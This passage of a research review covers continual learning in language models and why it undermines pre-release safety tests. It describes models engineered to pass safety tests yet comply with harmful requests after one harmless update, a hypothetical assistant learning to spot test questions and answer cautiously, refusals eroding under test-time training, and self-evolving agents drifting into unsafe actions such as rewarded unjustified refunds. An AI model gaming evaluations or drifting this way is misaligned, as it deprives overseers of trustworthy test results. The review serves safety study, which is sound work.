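The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts. Part of its advantage came from a simpler optimizer, which also reduced forgetting in the other two methods but left them learning fewer facts. When all three used the same optimizer, the sparse method still forgot less. However, the ordinary model started at only about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the percentages describe changes in low scores.

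The results cover only factual questions and one small model, which had its memory layer from the start of training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to existing language models and also reports minimal forgetting on two sets of factual questions. Its different score for choosing slots improves retention when the new data gives only a weak signal, but the balance between learning and retention still depends on the task.

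The method could also help auditors narrow down where a model stored something it learned. Lin and colleagues found that a single fact typically involves 100 to 500 slots, and an operator could record which slots each update changed. That record wouldn't make the slots' contents readable.

### Models that write their own lessons

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the model's training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let the model write its own. In their method, SEAL, a language model is given a passage and prompted to list its implications. It then trains on this list, called a self-edit, and answers questions about the text without seeing the passage again.

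An outer loop of reinforcement learning improves the self-edits. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five versions, trains a separate copy on each, and tests the copies. It then learns to write more like the version that led to the best answers. Two rounds of this, with a model of seven billion weights, gave the following accuracy:

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
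|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and untrained self-edits | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and text written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | **47.0%** | **43.8%** |

Training on the raw passage barely helped, so the way the material is written matters a lot. After two rounds, a small model wrote better training material for itself than the much larger GPT-4.1 did.

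The model trained on all 200 passages in one run, so that result isn't evidence of continual learning. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits one after another, accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, although it did not collapse completely. SEAL has no mechanism to prevent this. It is also slow to train, since testing a single self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. Training requires questions with known answers to determine which edits worked, and an ordinary conversation with a user doesn't supply them.

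### A stream of twenty facts

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues directly tested sequences of updates in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (July 2026). They taught 20 invented facts to a model with four billion weights. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a new LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights before training the next. Their questions tested whether the model could state a fact and whether it could use it, for example by working out that a Zorvathine container would melt if it held liquid nitrogen.

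The team compared training on the same statement repeated in two formats with training on 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After the 20th fact, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19, compared with 46% for the model trained on varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the results were 3% and 37%.

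The most surprising result is that the model remembered a fact better when later facts were taught with varied examples, while varying the material for the fact itself made no clear difference. O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact, followed by ten more, and changed the material for the first fact and the later ones independently. The model answered 44 to 48% of questions about the first fact correctly when the later facts used varied examples, but only 8 to 9% when they used repeated statements. A developer therefore can't make a lesson last just by teaching it well, because retention depends on what the model learns next. Repeated statements may have caused more forgetting because they moved the weights further, which O'Neill and colleagues did not control for.

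Other remedies did not close the gap. Distillation trains a copy of the model without the fact in its prompt to match the outputs of a copy that has it. With three versions of this method, 13 to 31% of answers were correct. O-LoRA adds a penalty that pushes each new adapter to use different directions from the earlier ones. It scored 46.7% on questions that required using a fact, compared with 44.4% without the penalty, which isn't a clear improvement.

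The damage went beyond the 20 facts. On 100 unrelated items covering mathematics, general knowledge and following a format, the model's average fell from 81.0% to 62.3%, even with varied examples. Its accuracy in using new facts in its prompt also fell, from 83.3% to 73.9%. This is a serious failure for a product meant to learn from every working day, because 20 facts is a tiny amount. However, ordinary updates might do less harm, since the invented facts mostly contradicted what the model already knew.

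The model could retain information about a fact even when it could no longer answer any question about it. In these cases, the original statement of the fact typically kept about 69% of the rise in probability it had gained from training. Most of the wrong answers contained something from a fact taught later. A model's failure to answer is therefore weak evidence that an unwanted lesson has left its weights.

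### Context and weights in working agents

An agent that works in one place for a long time, such as a programming assistant for one company's code, could learn by keeping notes, changing its weights, or both. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares these options using a model with nine billion weights on 109 tasks in four environments. The agent attempted each new task 16 times, and the researchers scored these attempts before it could learn from any of them, so the score measures what it had learned from earlier tasks.

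To learn in context, the agent kept transcripts of earlier attempts and their results in its context window. The best policy for choosing transcripts kept one successful attempt per task until the context window was full. To learn in its weights, the agent trained a LoRA adapter that persisted from task to task. One training method, GRPO, is reinforcement learning that favours attempts with above-average rewards. The other, SDPO, trains the agent to imitate a copy of itself that has seen a successful attempt or feedback on a failed one. The table shows average success rates over five random task orders. Wherever the agent kept transcripts, it used the best policy for choosing them.

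| What the agent keeps | Code repository | File management | Simulated laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights (SDPO) | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| Weights (GRPO) | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context | 33.4% | **78.2%** | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Context and weights (SDPO) | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
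| Context and weights (GRPO) | **37.6%** | 74.5% | **58.1%** | **36.3%** | **51.6%** |

Keeping transcripts raised the average by 20.6 points, and reinforcement learning alone raised it by 8.2. Adding reinforcement learning to the best context policy gained another 2.2 points, which is small compared with the variation between task orders. But reinforcement learning raised the average under all four context policies, by as much as 6.3 points, so the benefit is probably real. SDPO alone made the agent much worse at managing files, which shows that updates based on an agent's own experience can do harm.

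The two kinds of learning also affected the agent's habits differently. When it could see old transcripts, it stopped looking up things it had already found out, which saved time, but it also began to skip checks it still needed. In the database tasks, it increasingly submitted an answer without running any queries. When it was also trained with reinforcement learning, it went back to running queries while still avoiding unnecessary searches elsewhere.

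Mirtaheri and colleagues scored the agent only in the environment where it was learning, so their results don't show whether its weight updates caused the kind of general damage to its other abilities that O'Neill and colleagues found.

### How far this has reached products

Learning that persists in a model's weights after deployment is still mainly a research topic. Around the start of 2026, Transformer reported that frontier models' weights are frozen once deployed. Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, wrote in October 2025 that language models are typically static after deployment. Mirtaheri and colleagues, most of them at Apple, write in a paper dated November 2026 that developers mainly apply reinforcement learning and self-distillation before deployment. But they also cite a few recent research systems that update a deployed agent's weights.

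Some products come closer to continual learning after deployment. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers adapt Gemini models with LoRA, as Transformer notes, but customers start this fine-tuning deliberately, and it doesn't happen as people use the model. Some companies also retrain models frequently on live user feedback and release the results as new checkpoints.

Some leading figures in the industry had expected faster progress. According to Transformer, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued in June 2025 that it was a major obstacle that would take more than a few years to overcome, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed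 that it was a major problem.

The published evidence from 2026 fits Patel's view better. A method isn't a satisfying solution if the model loses more than half of what it learned over 20 facts, and most of the methods in the earlier Qwen3-8B comparison also reduced performance on at least one subject. But these experiments used models with four to nine billion weights, and a large company could have better methods that it hasn't published.

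### Whether text memory is enough

Some observers think the problem doesn't need solving. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI quoted in *Transformer*, argues that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more modest claim that language models could transform society even if they never learned continually.

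The experiments support this position. Text memory was by far the more useful of the two for the agents that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested. When O'Neill and colleagues put an invented fact in the prompt, the unmodified model gave an answer consistent with it 91% of the time. A note also works from the next task onwards and does not change the abilities stored in the weights.

The case for relying on stored text is weaker for skills. Lin and colleagues accept that retrieving text is the natural solution for facts, but doubt that it suits reasoning or programming, where it is hard to know which past experience to retrieve. A model must also reprocess its notes each time it uses them. In the database environment, which had twice as many tasks as any other, reinforcement learning alone did slightly better than keeping transcripts. Mirtaheri and colleagues mention that CLaaS found weight updates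 more effective than context on a task with adversarial instructions.

Text memory is clearly the better choice for now for a company that wants an assistant to remember its customers and procedures. An agent that has to become a better programmer over several years may also need weight updates, but the longest sequence in the agent comparison had only 44 tasks, which is too short to show whether it does.

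## What a test before release can establish

A company that lets an assistant learn in its weights also has to decide how long to rely on the safety tests it ran before release. Such tests have limits even for a frozen model. Suppose testers choose 3,000 harmful requests at random from a large collection and the model refuses them all. They can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than 0.1% of the requests in that collection, but they have learned little about other kinds of requests. The 0.1% figure holds as long as the system stays the same.

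### Why a test result can expire

For a model that keeps learning, the result may lose its value over time:

1. A test describes the checkpoint that the testers examined.
2. Users of a learning model meet later versions.
3. Good behaviour in the tested checkpoint does not limit how badly later versions can behave.
4. So the result becomes weaker evidence about the model in use as learning proceeds.

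The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Before release, testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. After release, it updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

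Six months later, the test report could be wrong in several ways. CodeBot may have learned how to exploit vulnerabilities from security researchers who were discussing them for good reasons. It may refuse less often, because users who objected to a refusal usually turned out to be legitimate. It may also have learned to recognize the formal, systematic style of test questions and answer them more cautiously, and then repeating the original test would give false reassurance. All of this could happen without an attacker, because CodeBot's safety training is stored in the same weights that its users' feedback keeps changing.

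The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an evaluation of a model that keeps learning has a half-life. The comparison is useful but suggests steady decay, and such a model could instead behave as tested for months and then change within a week.

CodeBot is a thought experiment, but the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) has a similar concern about audits in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*. An audit shows what a model can do before release, but a pharmaceutical company could later add to the model's dangerous abilities by accident, just by using it. If each user's copy learns separately, there will be at least as many models as users.

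According to Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, the main drawback of learning after release is "loss of certification", rather than computing time. Benchmark reports, red-team reviews and any outside approval all refer to the exact numbers in the released file. Their method keeps that file unchanged while the model learns. It applies to models that store each weight in 4 bits, which allows only 16 levels, so a range of values rounds to each level. The method keeps each weight in use within the range that rounds to its stored level. For example, a model could use 0.53 for a weight stored as 0.5, because 0.53 still rounds to 0.5. Deleting the update restores the released model exactly. But the updated model gives different answers, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that the original tests apply to it. An auditor who only checks that the file is unchanged would not detect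 the different answers.

Stephanie Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk she updated in February 2026, applies the argument to two standard safety tools. A model card is a document that reports a model's test results and limitations. The results come from a static model at release, so readers can't assume they still hold after the model has changed. Preference training teaches a model to give answers that people or another AI system would rate highly. It is a large and expensive part of development, and Chan argues that developers can't repeat it continually. If later learning weakens its effects, the developer may be unable to restore them as fast as they disappear. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests an option that may be cheaper, which is to give the model a small amount of training in its intended character each day before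 it returns to service.

### How identical networks can learn differently

The least obvious step in the argument is that good behaviour now does not limit bad behaviour later. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, turn this into a mathematical claim. They start with a set O of forbidden pairs, each consisting of an input x and an output y that the model should not give for it, such as a request for help with a bomb and a set of working instructions. They then define two properties:

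- A model f is statically aligned if f(x) ≠ y for every pair in O.
- It is robustly aligned for a dataset V if it is still statically aligned after one gradient step on V, whatever the size of the step.

"Aligned" here only means that the model avoids the listed outputs. A step of size zero changes nothing, so every robustly aligned model is also statically aligned. Bakman and colleagues prove that, except in some special cases, every choice of O and V allows statically aligned models that are not robustly aligned. They also prove that no test based on outputs alone can certify that a model is robustly aligned, even if the tester can ask unlimited questions and V contains only harmless examples.

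A network's output depends on the combined effect of its layers, while its gradient also depends on how that effect is divided between them. For example, two networks, P and Q, might each compute W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the first and second layers. The input (1, 0) stands for an ordinary question with a correct output of 2. The input (0, 1) stands for a harmful request, where an output of 0 means refusal and 1 means compliance.

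| | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of W₁ | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 10) and (0, 10) |
| W₂ | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Outputs before the update: ordinary, harmful | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Outputs after the update: ordinary, harmful | 1.21, 0 | 1.31, 1 |

Before the update, W₂W₁ equals (1, 0) in both networks, so they give the same output for every input. But in Q, the harmful request produces a 10 in both hidden neurons, and Q refuses only because W₂ subtracts one neuron's value from the other's.

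Now each network takes one gradient step on the ordinary question, with the loss ½(output − 2)² and a learning rate of 0.1. In both, the first entry of W₂ rises from 1 to 1.1. P's answer to the harmful request doesn't change, because that request doesn't activate P's first neuron. In Q, the two tens no longer cancel, and the output for the harmful request becomes 1.1 × 10 − 10 = 1. Both networks have improved on the ordinary question, and no weight in either has moved by more than 0.1, but Q now complies with the harmful request.

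The general proof uses the same trick. It multiplies W₁ by an invertible matrix and W₂ by its inverse. The two cancel out in the output but not in the gradient, so with a suitable matrix, a single gradient step makes the network produce a chosen forbidden output. Bakman and colleagues also prove that the number of forbidden outputs a network can hide this way can grow in proportion to its number of hidden neurons.

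Someone who has the weights can calculate the gradients and immediately tell P from Q. The theorem therefore applies only to testers who are limited to asking questions, and it is a reason to give auditors more access.

### One harmless update to a language model

To see whether real language models can behave like network Q, Bakman and colleagues built fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which have about three and seven billion weights. They tested the original and fragile versions before and after one gradient step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. The tests covered 500 harmful instructions, trivia questions, and invented people's private facts, which the models were supposed to withhold.

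| Model | Safe responses to harmful instructions | Correct trivia answers | Private facts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 97.5% → 97.3% | 58.8% → 58.2% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama, fragile | 95.4% → 8.5% | 54.9% → 6.2% | 0% → 100% |
| Mistral, original | 85.2% → 80.9% | 63.5% → 67.2% | 12.5% → 15.0% |
| Mistral, fragile | 94.8% → 4.4% | 61.4% → 12.6% | 0% → 100% |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral was safer than the original on the harmful instructions and revealed fewer private facts. A company choosing between the two on those results would have wrongly picked the fragile model.

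The damage also lasted. After 200 gradient steps on the same harmless data, the fragile Llama still gave safe responses to only 18.5% of the harmful instructions. But the effect depended on the update's data and step size. After a step on school mathematics problems, the two fragile models still gave 92.3% and 85.3% safe responses. The effect disappeared with a step ten times smaller than the one in the table. The models built for that step size already did badly on safety before the update, and the update barely changed their scores.

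A tester who can update a copy of the model could therefore learn more by running a few trial updates and repeating the tests. Trial updates on Alpaca examples would have identified both fragile models. A tester who used only mathematics problems would probably have approved the Llama, so the trial data needs to resemble what the model will learn from in use.

These experiments prove that such models can exist. Bakman and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training produces them, though they think milder forms, such as failures after many harmless updates, may occur naturally. The original models barely changed in the same tests, which suggests that extreme fragility is uncommon. Unlike P and Q, the fragile language models differed slightly from the originals before the update, so a broad enough test might have detected them. Bakman and colleagues reply that someone could build a fragile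 model to pass any fixed benchmark. That possibility matters most when the tester has reason to distrust whoever supplied the model.

### Whether small updates are safe

Small updates usually make small changes, as the original Llama's scores show, so a test result is still good evidence just after the first small update to an ordinary model. But the size of an update to the weights does not reliably predict the size of its effect. Liu and colleagues kept each weight within its rounding range, and their models still learned 83 to 99% of a collection of real facts. In one sequence of updates, the score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, dropped by 8.2 points after the first task.

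Small changes can also add up. A model that updates every minute does so 525,600 times a year. If each update lowered its refusal rate by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, the rate would fall by about 53 points in that year. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower the rate by that amount, the changes would mostly cancel, and the typical total would be less than a tenth of a point. The total therefore depends heavily on whether the updates push in a consistent direction, as the users' objections to refusals do in the CodeBot example.

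The decline may also speed up. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) derives conditions under which the loss of alignment early in fine-tuning grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. If it grew at exactly that rate, a drop of 0.001 points after 100 updates would become 10 points after 1,000. The result is theoretical and covers a limited period, but *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) also reports that a model tolerated moderate drift before its safety fell sharply. A good retest result after the first week is therefore weak evidence that the model will still be safe in the tenth week.

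A developer can do better by restricting the updates. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a region around the released weights in which every set of weights meets a stated requirement. If an update would take the weights outside the region, their method moves them back inside. Suppose the predictor y = wx is released with w = 1, and its answer to x = 1 must never exceed 1.4. The safe region is then every w up to 1.4, and if an update set w to 1.5, the method would reduce it to 1.4.

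This gives a test before release the limit on later versions that it lacks according to the expiry argument. The guarantee doesn't depend on the new data or the training method. But it covers only the requirement that the developer wrote down, and if that requirement concerns a whole population of inputs, checking it on a sample leaves some chance of error. A small region also limits how much the model can learn. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on tasks such as recognizing digits and classifying hate speech, which are much easier to specify than the safe behaviour of a general assistant.

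### Frequent releases and memory files

Frozen models don't stay in service for long either, because developers keep replacing them. The clearest example is Composer, Cursor's coding model, which in one sense is always learning from its users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes collecting users' reactions, adjusting all the weights and releasing a new checkpoint as often as every five hours.

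But Cursor evaluates every new checkpoint before releasing it, so its users only get tested versions. The expiry argument applies to what a model learns between tests, whether or not the developer calls the result a new version. Jackson and colleagues describe checks for a general drop in quality but don't mention safety tests, so a new checkpoint could pass and still be less safe than the last one. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that AI companies may keep their most freely learning agents inside the company and release tested snapshots to the public, which would also preserve testing before release.

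Memory files can make a test result unreliable even if a model's weights never change, because they already alter the behaviour of models with frozen weights. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that tests of an updated system have to include its retained memory, tool policies and workflows. Testers can write artificial memories before release, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that months of real work produce long chains of cause and effect that are hard to fake. For this reason, Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to follow a system's behaviour as its experience accumulates.

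Results from a test before release can also become outdated for systems that learn by saving text to a memory file. This is less of a problem than for other systems that keep learning, because the operator can correct or clear the file. Testers can also write deliberately bad memories and see how the model responds.

### The cost of testing every version

In principle, a developer could solve the problem by testing every version before anyone uses it. Chan argues that whether this is feasible depends on how many models there are and how often they change. She considers one scenario in which every Fortune 500 company has a model that updates every minute, and another in which half of all adults have a personal assistant that learns about their lives.

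The table estimates the testing burden if an automated safety test takes two hours on one machine, there are six billion adults, and each personal assistant updates once a night. These figures are illustrative.

| Case | Separate models | Tests per day | Machines running all day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model, updated every five hours | 1 | About 5 | Less than 1 |
| Fortune 500 companies, updated every minute | 500 | 720,000 | 60,000 |
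| Assistants for half of all adults, updated nightly | 3 billion | 3 billion | 250 million |

Testing a single shared model takes few resources. In the Fortune 500 case, each company's model would go through 120 more updates before test results arrived. Each company could instead collect two hours of updates and test them together, which would take only one machine per company. This would delay the model's learning by a few hours, which most businesses could accept. Human red-teaming would still be impractical, because at 40 hours of work for each batch, the 500 companies would need 30,000 people working eight hours a day.

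Batching updates would not make it feasible to test every personal assistant, because there are too many separate models. Even if each were updated only once a week, testing them all would require about 36 million machines. Testing a random sample is feasible, since 3,000 assistants a day would need only 250 machines. If all 3,000 passed, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all the assistants would fail the test. But with three billion assistants, nearly three million could still fail, and the sample would not identify them.

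Repeated testing can also make the tests less reliable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and Chan both warn that a model that learns from everything it sees may learn to pass its evaluations instead of becoming safer. Developers can keep the test questions out of the model's experience by testing a separate copy and then deleting it. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a developer who keeps only the updates that pass will gradually select for flaws the test doesn't detect. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* therefore calls for evaluating new versions separately from the scores used to choose them, which requires some tests that aren't used for selection.

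Chan also suggests methods that need little enough compute to run all the time. A classifier, a separate model that labels content as safe or unsafe, can check conversations as they happen. Probes that read a model's internal activity can do this about as well as a language model with a fraction of the compute. Metamorphic testing checks whether a model treats equivalent situations alike, which is useful when the correct answer itself changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey the traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, even if the laws change between 2025 and 2030. In her view, these methods are probably insufficient, and researchers had not yet tried them on models that learn continually.

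## Experiments on safety behaviour during continued learning

Researchers have begun to measure how a model's safety changes as it keeps learning. They usually give the model the same harmful requests before and after it learns. A judge, often another language model, then decides whether each response helps with the request. The share of responses that help is called the attack success rate, even when nobody is attacking the model.

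How alarming a result looks depends partly on how researchers count harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of giving at least one across ten independent tries, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

The oldest evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning, where a developer trains a released model on new data and keeps the new weights. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) credits Qi and colleagues (2023) and He and colleagues (2024) with showing that this can weaken refusals even if the data contains nothing harmful. It reports the same result for LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B after training on school mathematics, sentiment labels or code. The damage was worse when the data also included harmful examples.

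The paper treats the drop in refusals of harmful requests as catastrophic forgetting, because nothing in a mathematics dataset trains the model to keep refusing them.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B became substantially less safe after LoRA training on mathematics problems, though less so than after training on harmful data. A modified training method, designed to preserve the internal structure behind refusals, kept the models much safer while still achieving competitive mathematics scores.

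Training on harmless data doesn't always damage refusals. In a control run for *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a model's safety score only fell from 1.01 to 1.00 after training on ordinary Alpaca instructions and answers. Bakman and colleagues also saw almost no change in the original Llama after one gradient step on Alpaca data. A developer therefore can't tell whether a dataset will damage refusals by checking it for harmful content, and has to test the trained model.

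### Updates that last for one answer

Test-time training, unlike fine-tuning, usually changes a model's weights only temporarily. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) tested whether a model's refusals survive these brief changes. They gave 50 harmful requests to seven open models, which had between 1.5 and 70 billion weights. For each request, the model took one, two, five or ten gradient steps to better predict the request's text, then wrote ten responses. The software restored the original weights before the next request.

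When the updates used LoRA, the average share of requests that received at least one harmful response out of ten rose from 4% to 17%, even though nobody disguised the requests or supplied harmful answers to train on. The average share of individual responses that were harmful rose from about 1% to 8%.

| Model | No steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 6% | 8% | 8% | 4% |
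| Llama3 8B | 2% | 0% | 22% | 22% | 2% |
| Llama3 70B | 4% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 26% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 38% | 16% | 4% | 14% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 16% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Average | 4% | 12.9% | 9.7% | 7.4% | 5.7% |

The 17% average uses each model's worst result across four numbers of steps. When the number of steps is the same for every model, the average is lower, and after ten steps it is 5.7%. Picking the highest of four noisy results would also raise the average somewhat even if the updates had no effect. The 17% is therefore closer to a worst case for these settings than to what users of a typical product would experience.

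More steps did not consistently make the models less safe. Qwen2.5 7B was least safe after one step, while Llama3 8B answered none of the harmful requests after one step but 22% after two. A developer who tested only one setting could easily miss the problem.

The two largest models hardly changed. Llama3 70B's rise from 4% to 8% is only two more requests out of 50, and Qwen3 32B never exceeded its starting level. But Antonelli and colleagues adapted the training settings from smaller models instead of tuning them for the large ones, so better settings might have had more effect. On a harder set of 48 requests, mostly about weapons and illegal drugs, Qwen3 32B rose from 10.4% to 25%, while Llama3 70B stayed at or below its initial 2.1%. Adapting on the prompt alone through a commercial fine-tuning service, again without specially tuned settings, also had no effect on Qwen3 8B or gpt-oss-120b.

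Training on a single prompt can also break a model's output. The model may repeat one phrase, produce gibberish, or promise to help and then stop. When Antonelli and colleagues gave their safety judge 50 such outputs, it labelled all of them unsafe, although none contained harmful content. They therefore added a second judge to check whether each response was meaningful, and counted only those that were both meaningful and unsafe. The figures above include this correction.

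On 300 responses that people had labelled, the safety judge wrongly flagged 21 and missed 6. These errors probably don't explain the main result, because the same judge flagged none of the 500 responses that Qwen3 8B gave before adapting. They could still affect small differences between settings.

The models also refused fewer harmless requests. Llama3 8B refused 30% of a set of harmless requests before adapting and about 10% after two steps. Antonelli and colleagues conclude that test-time training makes models more compliant in general, without making them better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

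In this experiment, the model adapted on the harmful request itself. The experiment didn't test the important case in which a model first adapts on a long, harmless document and then receives a harmful request. The seven models were also ordinary language models, without the outer training loop that prepares a model such as End-to-End TTT for its updates. Deliberate misuse of test-time training was much more effective, with averages above 90%.

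### Agents that train on their own work

If an agent keeps its updates, each change can add to the last. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied this in agents that improve themselves by changing their memory, tools, workflow or model weights. They use "misevolution" to mean harmful changes that arise from this process without an attacker.

The researchers mainly examined models trained with Absolute-Zero to study changes to the weights. Absolute-Zero requires no outside training data. The model invents programming tasks and tries to solve them, and software runs the code to check the answers. The researchers ran three general safety tests on four models before and after this training. They also tested the two models specialized in code on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious software.

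| Starting model | HarmBench, safe | HEx-PHI, safe | SALAD-Bench, safe | RedCode-Gen, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B base | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5 14B base | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5 7B Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

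Every score fell. The smallest HarmBench drop, 4.5 points, amounts to only 18 of its 400 requests, but SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000, shows the same pattern. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the 7B models every ten steps, safety declined gradually.

However, these models gave unsafe responses to about a third of the HarmBench requests before any self-training, so the results are weaker evidence about a commercial assistant that already refuses harmful requests reliably. Llama3.1-70B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction training, also became less safe after a different kind of self-training, on planning tasks in environments that a language model had generated.

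The effects were more serious in SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer and practises on the kinds of task it has recently failed. On a test of risky computer tasks, the share it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3% overall, and from 18.2% to 71.4% for tasks involving phishing websites. Before self-training, the agent avoided clicking on such sites and refused some harmful instructions. Afterwards, it began carrying out a request to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers. However, unsafe completions of tasks involving CAPTCHAs, which are meant to keep out automated users, fell from 44.4% to 12.5%.

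### Changes outside the weights

The largest drop in refusals came from an agent whose weights never changed. Shao and colleagues ran SE-Agent, a programming agent based on the 480-billion-weight Qwen3-Coder, through three rounds of fixing real software problems. They then tested it on RedCode-Gen with its own summaries of the strategies it had used in its context. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its rate of successful harmful responses rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the summaries, it neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining quarter of cases.

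This is a serious problem for the idea that text memory is a safe alternative to weight updates, because even harmless-looking advice on completing programming tasks may weaken a strong refusal habit.

Another experiment tested whether agents would copy actions that had earned good ratings, even when those actions were bad for the user or the business. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases with invented histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one, an agent responded to a user who had been shot by offering reassurance and suggesting deep breathing. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the models that chose such actions in more than 60% of cases, although none of the tested models did so without the histories. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, so the experiment shows that such histories can mislead good models, but not how often real work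 would produce them.

In one simulation, a customer-service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B built up its own history. It behaved stably for dozens of rounds, then suddenly became much less safe at round 60. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it began to associate refunds with good ratings. The safety test used only ten questions every ten rounds, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

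Agents can carry mistakes from one task to another when they reuse tools. One agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which could help someone identify the patients. Across 25 test cases, agents based on eight models created or reused tools unsafely 65.5% of the time on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In a separate test, the researchers made 371 altered versions of eight popular software projects by hiding malicious code in them. The best of six models refused to turn these versions into tools only 7.3% of the time.

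The experiments show how reuse can spread a mistake, but these high failure rates don't show that learning made the agents less safe. The tool tests have no score from before the agents began collecting tools, and the same models might produce equally insecure code when writing it for a single task.

In the workflow experiment, software called AFlow searched over 20 rounds for a better way to organize calls to Qwen2.5-72B on programming problems. The winning workflow generated three answers independently and chose the best. On RedCode-Gen, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful harmful responses rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The selection step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could also be the most dangerous one. A reviewer who only read the workflow would probably have approved it, because nothing in it looks unsafe.

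### Experience from harmless tasks

Shao and colleagues' memory results could depend on a few unusual agents. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, using seven models whose weights stayed fixed. The agents first completed only harmless tasks, 812 on websites and 269 in a simulated household, and stored what they learned as reusable instructions. The researchers then gave them harmful tasks, with up to three relevant memories in the prompt at each step.

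The table shows the share of harmful tasks with unsafe outcomes, before and after the agents gained this experience.

| Model | BrowserART (web) | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
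| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% → 76.0% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0% → 73.0% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
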